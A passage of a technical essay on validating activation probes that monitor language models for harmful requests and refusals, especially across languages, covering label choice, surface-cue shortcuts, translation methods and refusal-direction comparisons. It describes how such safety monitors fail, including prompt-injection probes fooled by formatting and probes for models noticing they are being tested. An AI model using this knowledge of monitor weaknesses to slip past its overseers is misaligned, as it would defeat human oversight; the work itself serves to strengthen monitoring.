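What a probe measures depends on its training labels as well as its position in the model. Li and colleagues trained one probe on labels for the request and another on labels for the response, and read both at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the final token of the prompt. When a user asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refused, the probe for harmful requests gave 0.998 and the probe for unsafe responses gave 0.069. Both scores were right, because the request was harmful and the refusal was safe. Operators need the first score to find users with bad intentions and the second to catch bad answers.

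Substituting one for the other can look more successful than it is. In an earlier part of the Fujitsu audit, harmfulness probes averaged an AUROC of 0.98 for harmful requests and 0.83 for unsafe responses. The 0.83 sounds like a respectable prediction of behaviour, but a probe can get most of the way there while knowing nothing about how the model will respond. In the audit's later experiment, Llama saw 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and gave 49 unsafe responses. Suppose all 49 followed harmful requests, and a probe gives every harmful request the same high score and every harmless request the same low one. Each unsafe case then beats the 500 harmless requests and ties with the other 451 harmful ones, so

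$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{500 + 451/2}{951} \approx 0.76.$$

Computing the AUROC among harmful requests only solves this, because the probe would then score 0.5. On that test, the probes that Li and colleagues trained on response labels scored 0.973 on Llama, 0.898 on Gemma, 0.850 on Qwen3 and 0.810 on Mistral. These figures are somewhat imprecise, since three of the four models gave only about 50 unsafe responses, and other language models supplied the labels.

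Predicting behaviour can also be much harder than identifying a prompt's domain. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi started Llama's response with unsafe text and tested whether probes could predict what the model would do next. Probes identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly (0.999), but the best predictor of behaviour reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

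### Probes that learn surface cues

A probe trained on correct labels can still learn the wrong feature. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last layer's activations at the last token. The classifiers scored above 98% on new prompts from their training datasets. But when the harmful training prompts came from ForbiddenQuestions and the harmless ones from Alpaca, the classifiers caught between 0.4% and 15.2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, depending on the model. A likely reason is that they had learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench contain mostly instructions, so a classifier that had learned this distinction would label AdvBench prompts harmless.

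Three further studies in the paper looked for such cues:

- A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, and usually more than 95%.
- GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless.
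- When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, the probes recognised 83% to 100% of them as harmless. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a dataset of innocent prompts with alarming words.

The cleaned prompts are imperfect evidence. The instructions to GPT-4o called for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", which a model could reasonably read as a misspelt reference to a crime. AdvBench also contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the true-positive rate at one threshold. That rate can fall sharply even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

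Llorente-Saguer measured how well harmful prompts ranked above harmless ones and got a much better result. Directions fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The test included XSTest and two harmful datasets absent from the fitting. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the directions caught about 80% of harmful prompts. So English activations carry usable information about harm, but a particular probe may not have found it. XSTest made up only part of the harmless prompts, though, so the average is less informative about the hardest cases.

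### How the direction depends on the extraction prompts

A difference of means also depends on which prompts produced the two averages. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this for probes that detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. The usual method places tasks inside text that presents them as an evaluation, then inside text that suggests ordinary use, and subtracts one average activation from the other. Noël wrote six versions of each text and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks identical.

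Two directions built from the same pair of texts on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while the similarity between directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Of the variance in the directions, 27.3% was common to all the wordings, 39.9% was specific to the evaluation text and 31.5% to the ordinary-use text. The correlation between model size and score across four sizes of Qwen2.5 also depended on the wording, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variance in scores.

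Adding more tasks would barely help, because the variation comes from the wording. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine pairs of texts, assuming that models differ as much as published results imply. That estimate rests on four models, and the percentages concern awareness of testing, so they may not hold for harmfulness. But harmfulness directions vary in a similar way with subject matter. Zhao and colleagues found that they differ between categories of risk, and *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the open model OLMo, found that directions for different kinds of harm do not converge to a single direction.

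A cosine of 0.37 between an English and a Swahili direction would look like a large effect of language, but in Noël's experiment the directions from two English wordings differed by as much.

### Checks to run in English

**Matched harmless prompts.** For each harmful prompt, the tester writes a harmless one with the same topic and grammar and a similar length. The tester could pair the request about a neighbour's email with "How can I get back into my own email account without resetting the password?" A probe fails if it flags most of the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones.

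Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this failure in probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while working for someone else. When they compared each attack with the same point in the same task without the attack, standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87, but at the default threshold the probes flagged 80% of the harmless versions. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices in the attack's formatting. Adding harmless cases like these, and attacks without the formatting, to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. In applications absent from the training data, however, the retrained probes caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

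**Length and word baselines.** The tester trains one classifier on text length alone and another on word counts, using the same training and test prompts as the probe. If either baseline scores close to the probe, the test cannot rule out that the probe is counting words, and the tester needs harder prompts. Kale and Vishwanath used seven numbers describing position and length to reach 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test for injections. Word counts alone reached 0.993 on both the evaluation-awareness and the refusal data that Noël examined.

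A probe that predicts behaviour also needs checking against response length. In one Fujitsu audit scenario, where the chatbot's persona changed, response length alone scored 0.995 on Llama, while the probe scored 0.728.

The tester builds the direction separately from several independently written sets of extraction prompts and scores the same test requests with each version. If the ranking of requests changes substantially, the score depends on the wording or subject matter of the extraction set. Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, also helps. The real direction should clearly outscore the shuffled ones, because picking the best of thirty layers can make even a meaningless direction look good. Noël's shuffled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores they were checking.

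**Held-out content.** Splitting prompts at random is not enough, because near-copies can end up in both the training and test sets. One of Li and colleagues' datasets had 1,000 rows but only 700 distinct requests, and some of the text around the requests included item numbers that correlated with the labels. Swapping in synonyms lowered AUROC by just 0.7 points, but this check could not reveal the effect of the item numbers because it left them in place. The tester should keep all copies of a request together and also leave out whole datasets and whole categories of harm. A probe that learned the quirks of its training set will score well on the random split and much worse on the omitted material. The audit describes its pass mark, an AUROC of 0.75 on unseen categories, as a practical choice rather than an established standard.

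After fixing the numbering and grouping the copies, Li and colleagues tested their harmfulness probes on 800 requests from an outside dataset. The probes scored 0.873 to 0.886, while a word-frequency classifier trained on the same material scored 0.607.

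## Building equivalent test prompts in each language

Once a probe has passed these checks in English, the tester needs the same requests in other languages. A few bad translations can make a good probe look faulty. Suppose the monitor from the earlier example, which flags 97.7% of harmful English prompts, works equally well in Malay, but the translator accidentally turned 10 of the 100 harmful prompts into harmless ones. The monitor would then flag about 88% of the prompts labelled harmful, and its slope would seem to have fallen from 4 to 3.6.

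Psychologists call the job of preparing a test for another language or culture test adaptation. The International Test Commission, which sets standards for psychological testing, publishes guidelines for it. The *ITC Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests (Second Edition)* (2017) contain 18 guidelines in six groups, which also make a reasonable work plan for testing a probe:

| Group (number of guidelines) | What a probe tester would do |
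|---|---|
| Pre-condition (3) | Check that the construct means the same thing to speakers of each language |
| Test development (5) | Translate or write the prompts, get experts to review them, and try them out on a small scale |
| Confirmation (4) | Run the probe and test for bias and invariance |
| Administration (2) | Keep the system prompt, chat format and reading position the same |
| Scoring and interpretation (2) | Compare languages only as far as the level of invariance allows |
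| Documentation (2) | Record every change to a prompt and the evidence that its versions match |

### Construct, method and item bias

Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, distinguish bias in the construct, in the method of testing and in a single item, which is a question on a test. Earlier, prompts stood for the people taking the test and the probe stood for an item. For translation, it is more natural to treat the prompts as the items, since they are what the translator works on.

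All three kinds turned up when government AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Union jointly tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They graded the models' responses and did not test probes, but a probe tester would face the same problems with prompts and labels.

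Construct bias means that the construct itself differs between groups. Western intelligence tests, for example, leave out social skills that many other societies count as part of intelligence. Refusal can differ between languages in a similar way. English refusals in the exercise typically began with "I cannot", whereas Farsi ones often began with an explanation, and some offered a legal alternative without ever stating a refusal. A probe that had learned the English formula could miss these Farsi refusals, and better prompt translations would not fix this. The tester would have to define refusal more broadly, perhaps as not giving the help the user asked for, or limit the comparison to explicit refusals and report that limit.

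Method bias comes from the way people build or administer a test, and it usually affects most items at once. In one experiment that van de Vijver and Tanzer describe, Scottish children were better than Zambian children at sorting photographs of animals and vehicles, but the difference disappeared when they sorted miniature models. The joint exercise told translators to leave names such as Jane Smith unchanged. In Farsi, this put left-to-right English text inside right-to-left sentences, which often displayed inconsistently. If a probe gave these prompts lower scores than the English ones, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was Farsi itself or the mixing of languages.

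Item bias affects individual prompts. One English prompt in the exercise asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "copy", which sounds much more innocent. Translating a word that should stay in English can also cause problems. Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the translator changed "Hello" to the Malay spelling *Helo*, and the model refused because *Helo* is not an English word.

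Awkward phrasing that lowers all scores equally looks like a change in the intercept. A mistake like *menyalin* affects only harmful prompts, so it also looks like a smaller slope. Prompts that are equivalent in English and French still need to be checked for English and Swahili.

### Ways to produce the prompts

Van de Vijver and Hambleton (1996), in *Translating tests*, describe three options, which are to apply the test in a literal translation, adapt parts of it, or assemble a new one. For safety prompts, the practical choices are:

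| Method | What it keeps | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | A matching English prompt, at very low cost | The words that make a request harmful, and natural phrasing |
| Two translators and an adjudicator | A matching English prompt, and usually its meaning | Relevance to local users |
| Localized rewriting | The user's aim, in a plausible local setting | An exact match in topic, length and vocabulary |
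| Prompts written natively | The way people really write | Any matching English prompt |

Machine translation needs more correction in some languages than in others. In the joint exercise, the Cantonese translations kept slipping into Mandarin and simplified characters, and a native speaker had to edit them heavily. Errors can also accumulate when a prompt is translated more than once. The Telugu versions of some Japanese prompts came from an English translation, so any mistake in the English carried over.

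The European Social Survey uses a method called TRAPD, short for translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. Translators prepare independent drafts, the team reviews them together, and an adjudicator makes the final decisions. The team then tests the translation on a few speakers before the main study. This costs more than hiring one translator, but comparing two drafts often reveals a choice that a single translator would have made without noticing.

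Localized rewriting changes more than literal translation does and might replace an American tax form with a Kenyan one. That removes a source of confusion, but the new form could also change the probe's score for reasons unrelated to language. The LoDNA dataset provides literal and localized versions of the same prompts, so researchers can measure this effect by testing both.

Prompts written natively in each language are the best guide to how a monitor will do on real traffic. The joint exercise's Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, but people may well write to a chatbot in informal Farsi, which is substantially different. Natively written prompts have no matching English versions, however, so the tester can't subtract one language's score from the other's. For this reason, Van de Vijver and Tanzer rule out comparing average scores when the researcher has assembled a new test. The tester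 can still compute AUROC and error rates within each language.

A sensible compromise is to compare languages using carefully translated prompt pairs, and to use a separate set of prompts originally written in each language to check whether the monitor works for the people who will use it.

### Why back-translation can approve a bad translation

Back-translation checks the translation of a prompt. If an English prompt has been translated into Swahili, a second translator who hasn't seen the original translates it back into English, and the tester compares the two English versions. The method is popular partly because the tester doesn't need to know Swahili.

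Back-translation can miss a bad translation because a good back-translator can repair it. Suppose the first translator renders "How do I launder money?" word for word as *Ninawezaje kuosha pesa?* ("How can I wash money?") instead of using *kutakatisha fedha*, the usual Swahili term for money laundering. The back-translator guesses what the writer meant and restores "launder". The two English versions match, but a Swahili reader might think the question is about cleaning dirty banknotes.

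A school test item asked where a bird with webbed feet was most likely to live. The Swedish version translated "webbed feet" as "swimming feet", which gave away the answer. Van de Vijver and Tanzer think back-translation would probably have missed this. Van de Vijver and Hambleton write that translators who expect a back-translation may choose stilted, literal wording because it is easier to translate back.

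Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give examples of both kinds of error from a European survey. The German version of "downhearted and depressed" used *depressiv*, which tends to suggest the clinical condition. It was back-translated as "depressed", so comparing the English versions did not reveal the problem. In another question, "a club, society or an association" was back-translated as "an association, a collective or a federation", which wrongly suggested that the German was faulty. Back-translation did catch one real mistake, in which charities' campaigning had been translated as election campaigning.

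*Assessing the use of back translation* (Behr, 2017) compared back-translation with native speakers' checks of the same survey. Back-translation found some problems but missed many others and raised quite a few false alarms. When other people repeated the comparison of English versions, they didn't consistently flag the same passages. In *Cultural adaptation and validation of the Attribution Questionnaire*, a Swedish study of attitudes to disability pension applicants, an expert committee also noticed problems of meaning that back-translation had missed. There is much less evidence on whether team translation produces better data, and Behr and Hanke were still planning an experiment to find out.

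### What automatic quality scores can catch

A tester with thousands of translations may want a program to pick out the bad ones. chrF, a common choice, compares a translation with a reference translation that a person has written. It counts matching sequences of one to six characters and computes

$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. People usually report the result out of 100.

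Suppose the reference translation of "How do I forge my manager's handwriting?" is *Bagaimana cara memalsukan tulisan tangan pengurus saya?* If a translator replaces *memalsukan* ("forge") with *menyalin* ("copy") and changes nothing else, the chrF is 81. A correct but colloquial version, *Macam mana nak palsukan tulisan bos saya?*, scores 42. chrF measures similarity in spelling, so the translation that loses the harmful meaning scores much higher here.

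COMET-Kiwi is a neural network trained on many human ratings of translations. It reads the source and the translation, without a reference translation, and predicts how highly a person would rate the translation. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that chrF would score low. But it gives one score to the whole sentence, so mistranslating a word that determines whether a request is harmful may have little effect on the score. It was also trained on far more ratings in some languages than in others, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in Swahili as in French, which is the same problem the tester is trying to study in the probe.

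These scores are more useful for deciding which translations to review first than for approving them. Within each language, a reviewer could start with the lowest-scoring prompts and then check a random sample of the rest for errors the program missed.

### Judging the labels again

A prompt may need a new label even when it is translated perfectly. One prompt in the joint exercise concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. It was meant to test misuse, but the Cantonese annotators judged responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt had become harmless. Speakers of one language can live under several legal systems, so the tester needs to specify a country as well as a language.

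Custom and connotation can matter too. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, gives the example of "talkative", whose translations can be unflattering in German, Portuguese and Samoan. Similarly, a request that sounds like a joke in one language may sound like a threat in another.

At least two native speakers should therefore label every prompt using the same written policy, without seeing its English label or its probe score. Hiding the probe score is particularly important because if reviewers re-examine only the Swahili prompts that score unexpectedly low, and discard the ones they can find fault with, the probe will look more consistent than it is.

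When a label changes, the tester should remove that prompt from comparisons in both languages. Van de Vijver and Hambleton give the same advice for non-equivalent test questions, but note that such questions can still be useful within one group. The *Waste Land* prompt could stay in the Canadian Cantonese test as a harmless example.

### What the joint exercise found about automated judges

Another language model, called a judge, often labels responses as refusals or as unsafe. The joint exercise compared such a judge with human annotators on responses to prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to override a model's instructions). The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, though some languages had only part of the set.

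Human labelers rated an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's as acceptable. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, especially for jailbreaking, but both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. The judge's labels differed from the human labels most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In the other four languages, they differed in no more than 5% of cases.

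Even a low rate of disagreement can conceal serious errors. The Japanese team published full counts for 400 responses from each model:

| Japanese responses | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Refusals according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the judge | 67 | 150 |

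The judge's labels matched human labels on 95% of Model 2's responses, but it rejected only 11 of the 30 that humans found unacceptable. It never rejected a response that humans accepted. If a tester used the judge's labels to evaluate a perfect probe for unsafe responses, 40 of the probe's correct detections on Model 1 would be counted as false alarms.

Across the exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed most often when a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway, because the judge accepted the response on the basis of the warning. Other errors were specific to a language. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response. In Swahili, it counted more refusals than the human annotators did, yet it missed one that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"). A tester therefore needs to check the judge against human labels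 in each language, counting its misses and false alarms separately.

The human labels were also imperfect. Farsi and Telugu each had only one annotator, and four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several responses. Annotators could also see the judge's verdict, which may have swayed them, so their true disagreement with the judge could be higher. Vij and colleagues recommend hiding such information, having annotators check each other's work, and running each test more than once.

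Some responses were acceptable only because the model had misunderstood. Many Telugu responses counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. The participants added a "not applicable" label for edge cases, and the report recommends further labels for irrelevant or incomprehensible text. Without such labels, a probe that correctly recognised a harmful request might look wrong because the model had replied with nonsense.

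The models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. One answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English, and neither replied fully in Cantonese very often. A probe that reads the first model's responses to the Telugu prompts would mostly be reading English. The Malay team suggested ending each prompt with *Sila jawab dalam Bahasa Melayu* ("Please respond in Malay"). This could work, but David and Fomin found that a short instruction just before the reading position can change a probe's accuracy, so the tester should add an equivalent instruction in every language, including English.

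### One prompt from start to finish

The tester wants Swahili versions of the earlier English request, "How can I get into my neighbour's email account without them knowing?", and its harmless counterpart, "How can I get back into my own email account without resetting the password?"

The tester first writes a note for the translators. The harmful version must make clear that the account belongs to someone else, that the owner doesn't know, and that the user wants a method. Translators can change the neighbour to a colleague if necessary. The tester keeps "get into" and "them" because real users write this way, and she explains both in the note, although Van de Vijver and Hambleton pass on advice to avoid colloquial phrases and vague pronouns in text meant for translation. If she simplified the English, she would have to run the probe on the new English version too.

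Two translators then work separately. One writes *Ninawezaje kuingia kwenye akaunti ya barua pepe ya jirani yangu bila yeye kujua?* The other uses *kudukua*, "hack", in place of *kuingia*, "enter". Both are good Swahili, but *kudukua* names the offence, which the English does not. A probe that responds to alarming words might give the second version a higher score for that reason alone, so the adjudicator chooses *kuingia*.

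The twin becomes *Ninawezaje kuingia tena kwenye akaunti yangu ya barua pepe bila kuweka upya nenosiri?* Both Swahili prompts now use *kuingia*, just as both English prompts use "get". If the harmful prompt had used *kudukua*, the verb alone would have distinguished it from its twin, and the Swahili slope could have looked larger than it was.

Next, two Swahili speakers who haven't seen the English explain in their own words what each user wants, and then label both requests. Suppose one of them marks the twin as harmful because avoiding a password reset sounds like something a phone thief might ask about. The reviewers discuss it using the written policy. If they still disagree, the tester drops both prompts in both languages, since removing only the Swahili twin would leave the two languages with different content. If they agree, she saves the final texts with the drafts, the labels and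 the reasons for each decision. These records will help her trace any mistranslations she may later find when analyzing individual prompts.

### Keeping all versions in the same split

The earlier rule about keeping copies of a request together also covers its translations, localized rewrites and harmless twin. All of them should go into the same part of the data, whether for training the probe, setting its threshold or testing it. Otherwise a probe could do well on the Swahili email request just because it had trained on the English one.

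Randomly splitting the individual texts almost guarantees this problem. Suppose 200 harmful prompts and their 200 twins each exist in ten languages, making 4,000 texts. If each text has a 70% chance of going into the training set, the chance that none of a given test prompt's 19 related texts goes into it is $0.3^{19}$, or less than one in a billion.

The tester should instead number each of the 200 families before translation, then split the families by number. Holding out 60 families provides 1,200 test texts, but only 60 harmful and 60 harmless prompts in each language, which is far too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate.

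## Comparing the refusal direction between languages

A tester can use matched prompts in two languages to build a direction for the same concept in each, then check whether the two directions agree. Researchers have mostly done this for refusal, and their results seem to conflict. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found roughly parallel directions in 14 languages. Oppong and colleagues found almost no agreement between English and four African languages. The two teams chose their prompts differently and may have read activations at different tokens, so we need to know how much these choices affect the comparison.

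### Three measures

For each language $L$, the tester computes the difference of means, $r_L = \mu_{\text{harmful},L} - \mu_{\text{harmless},L}$. Both averages must come from the same language, so that any shift shared by all activations in that language cancels. Raw projections, computed without this subtraction, can mislead. In Llama, harmful Swahili prompts had negative raw projections onto the English direction, yet Oppong and colleagues found that the Swahili difference of means pointed partly the same way as the English one.

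The cosine compares the directions of the two differences and ignores their lengths. The retained component, which Oppong and colleagues also report, takes length into account:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_L}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_L) \times \frac{\lVert r_L \rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}} \rVert}.$$

If the English difference is (2, 0) and the Swahili one is (1, 1), the cosine is 0.71 and the retained component is 50%. For a difference-of-means probe built in English, the retained component is the probe's slope in the other language divided by its slope in English. Metric invariance requires equal slopes, so the retained component must be 100%.

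The silhouette score measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate into clusters within one language. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to other prompts with the same label and $b$ its average distance to prompts with the other label. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all prompts. It is near 1 for tight clusters that are far apart and near 0 for overlapping ones.

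A probe can work well even when the silhouette is low, because the distances used to compute the silhouette include all the variation a probe can ignore. Suppose each activation has 3,584 dimensions with independent noise of SD 1, and the harmful and harmless averages are 10 SDs apart. A probe along the line between the averages would rank harmful prompts above harmless ones almost perfectly. But typical distances would be 84.7 within a label and 85.3 between labels, which gives a silhouette of only 0.007.

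### How noise lowers a cosine

Each direction is estimated from a limited sample of prompts, so it contains some error. If the errors in two languages are unrelated, they make both vectors longer without increasing their dot product, so the cosine falls below its true value.

To measure this, the tester randomly splits one language's prompts into halves, builds a direction from each half, and takes the cosine between them. Suppose this split-half cosine is 0.9 in English and 0.6 in Swahili, and the observed cosine between the two languages is 0.45. The full directions use twice as many prompts as the halves, so they are more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates their reliability as

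$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r},$$

which gives 0.947 for English and 0.75 for Swahili. Spearman's correction then divides the observed cosine by the square root of the product:

$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.947 \times 0.75}} \approx 0.53.$$

Even identical directions would have an observed cosine of only about 0.84 here. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same two formulas to check whether noise could explain low correlations between different models' errors.

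Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out how large the problem should be. With $n$ harmful and $n$ harmless prompts, activations of $d$ numbers, and averages $\rho$ noise SDs apart, the expected split-half cosine is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

On a small Qwen model with 256 English prompts of each kind, $\rho$ was between 33 and 61 depending on the layer, and split-half cosines were between 0.978 and 0.994, so noise had little effect. A tester can't assume that the English figure holds in another language, such as Swahili, because $\kappa$ depends on the square of $\rho$. If the separation in that language were a tenth of the largest English value, the expected split-half cosine would drop from 0.994 to 0.61.

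Using more prompts makes the estimated direction more stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that, for most of 36 datasets, directions estimated from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with a direction estimated from 500 pairs.

Translated prompts violate the assumption that the errors are unrelated. If the English sample has many questions about drugs, so does the Swahili one, and this skews both directions the same way. The observed cosine is then too high, and the correction raises it further, sometimes above 1. One solution is to build the English direction from half of the prompt families and the Swahili direction from the other half. The tester would then correct with the split-half cosines, without the Spearman–Brown step.

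Splitting families doesn't remove every effect of translation. Ramos Fernandez (2026), in *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, warns that probes trained on translations may agree because the model represents the sentences' general meaning similarly, whatever the probes are supposed to measure. The thesis compared probes that detect whether one sentence follows from another. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between probe weights was around 0.7 to 0.8 for pairs of English, Spanish and Dutch, and about 0.6 for pairs that included Japanese. For control probes trained on an unrelated task, it stayed below 0.2 in one of the two models, so general similarity between the languages probably doesn't explain most of the agreement in that model.

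Spearman's correction also cannot fix a systematic difference between two sets of prompts, such as the differences in wording that Noël studied. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) worked with English data. When they repeatedly drew 32 prompts of each kind from the same category, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech and declining an incomplete request, typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Even when the contrast was the same, between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, the average cosine across two datasets was only 0.70.

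### The case for a shared direction

Wang and colleagues machine-translated the same English prompts into 13 languages and built each refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They read activations at the post-instruction tokens, which *COSMIC* (2025) describes as the formatting markers between a user's message and the assistant's reply. These markers are the same whatever language the user writes in, which makes them a sensible choice for comparing languages.

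The refusal directions for different languages had consistently high cosine similarity at the layer and token where the researchers extracted them. In Llama-3.1-8B, similarity peaked around layer 12. The English direction also affects refusal in other languages, including some where the model rarely refuses.

But the researchers kept only harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse in the language being tested. Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba prompts in their tests, so the Yoruba direction was computed without most of the cases a safety team would worry about. It can show that a refusal in Yoruba looks internally like a refusal in English, but not whether a typical harmful Yoruba request moves the activations that way at all.

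Their silhouette scores are also hard to interpret. In Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22, although the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful German prompts. If these scores tracked safety, German should have scored far above Yoruba.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence for a shared harmfulness direction. Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmless twin, in English and five Indian languages. In the middle of Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, the harmfulness directions had an average cosine of 0.90 between English and an Indian language and 0.95 between two Indian languages. The twins make it less likely that this agreement comes from a difference in topic between the harmful and harmless prompts, which translation would preserve. At the same layer, the harmfulness direction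 was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction in every language, with cosines of 0.04 to 0.15, so a shared harmfulness direction doesn't establish a shared refusal direction.

### Where the agreement weakens

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among Wang and colleagues' 14. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated their procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik added:

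| Language | Harmful prompts the model complied with | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |

The 95% confidence intervals for English, Belarusian and Bashkir are far apart, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the differences in silhouette scores. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the other three differed substantially from it.

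At layer 30, the Bashkir refusal direction had a cosine of about −0.01 with the English one, but Ivanova found that the two aligned best at around layers 35 to 40. Tajik aligned best with English earlier, at around layers 20 to 25. A cosine near zero at one layer therefore doesn't show that two languages share nothing. A tester should compare several layers and choose the best one on separate prompts, so that the choice doesn't inflate the result.

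The Bashkir result may also be noisy. Wang and colleagues' procedure discards harmful prompts that the model isn't inclined to refuse, which could leave few in Bashkir, where the model complies with 88% of them. Ivanova gives confidence intervals for the silhouettes but no split-half cosines for the directions. Translation is another possible cause. Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three added languages, and was least confident in the Bashkir ones. All the results come from one model.

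### LoDNA and four African languages

Oppong and colleagues took more care over translation. Their LoDNA dataset contains harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, translated from the English collection Do-Not-Answer. Native speakers corrected the literal translations and also rewrote them to sound natural in their communities. Some changes were small. For example, in a request to open a fake bank account, the literal Swahili prompt uses *bandia* for "fake" and the localized one uses *feki*, a borrowing from English.

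The team studied four models but measured directions in three, Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used the fourth, AfriqueQwen, for plots and a review of its answers. All the measurements below come from layer 16, at the final token of the input. Each cell gives the retained component for literal prompts, then for localized ones:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
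|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1%, 1.9% | −7.4%, −7.6% | −1.2%, 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6%, −2.9% | −1.6%, −3.7% | 1.0%, −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4%, −7.7% | 27.3%, 27.7% | −1.1%, −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7%, 2.4% | 5.8%, 4.9% | 8.6%, 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama exceeded 10%, and its direction had a cosine of 0.46 with the English one in both the literal and localized versions. Every other cosine with English was between −0.15 and 0.15. But within each language, the literal and localized directions had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 with each other.

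Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety training transfers poorly to these languages. They suggest that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal. As evidence, they estimate that the models had only about a 1% chance of starting a reply with one of a list of standard refusals.

The models' replies make it doubtful that they always understood the requests. Qwen answered one Twi prompt in French and said the prompt seemed to be in Wolof. Mistral offered in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. The paper's main text treats this reply as clear understanding, but the note beside the example records only "limited understanding".

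### Testing the conclusion

Noise probably isn't the main explanation for the low cosines. If the true cosine were 0.5 and the English direction were almost noise-free, the reliability of the other direction would have to be about 0.01 to produce an observed cosine of 0.05. Noise also pulls cosines towards zero, so it doesn't easily explain −0.15 for Swahili in Mistral. But Oppong and colleagues don't report split-half cosines, and the high cosines between literal and localized versions can't replace them. Both versions ask for the same things, and both directions are computed by subtracting the same safe average, so the two directions share much of their error.

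The choice of safe prompts is a more serious problem. The English ones came from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, the Twi ones from parallel English and Twi text, and the rest from multilingual instruction datasets. The difference between harmful and safe prompts therefore also includes a difference in the type of text, which varies between languages.

This could produce both of the paper's main findings even if harmfulness had exactly the same direction everywhere. Suppose harmfulness adds a shared vector of length 1 in each language, while the difference in text type adds a vector of length 5, at right angles to harmfulness and to its counterpart in the other language. The cosine between languages is then

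$$\frac{1}{1+25} \approx 0.04,$$

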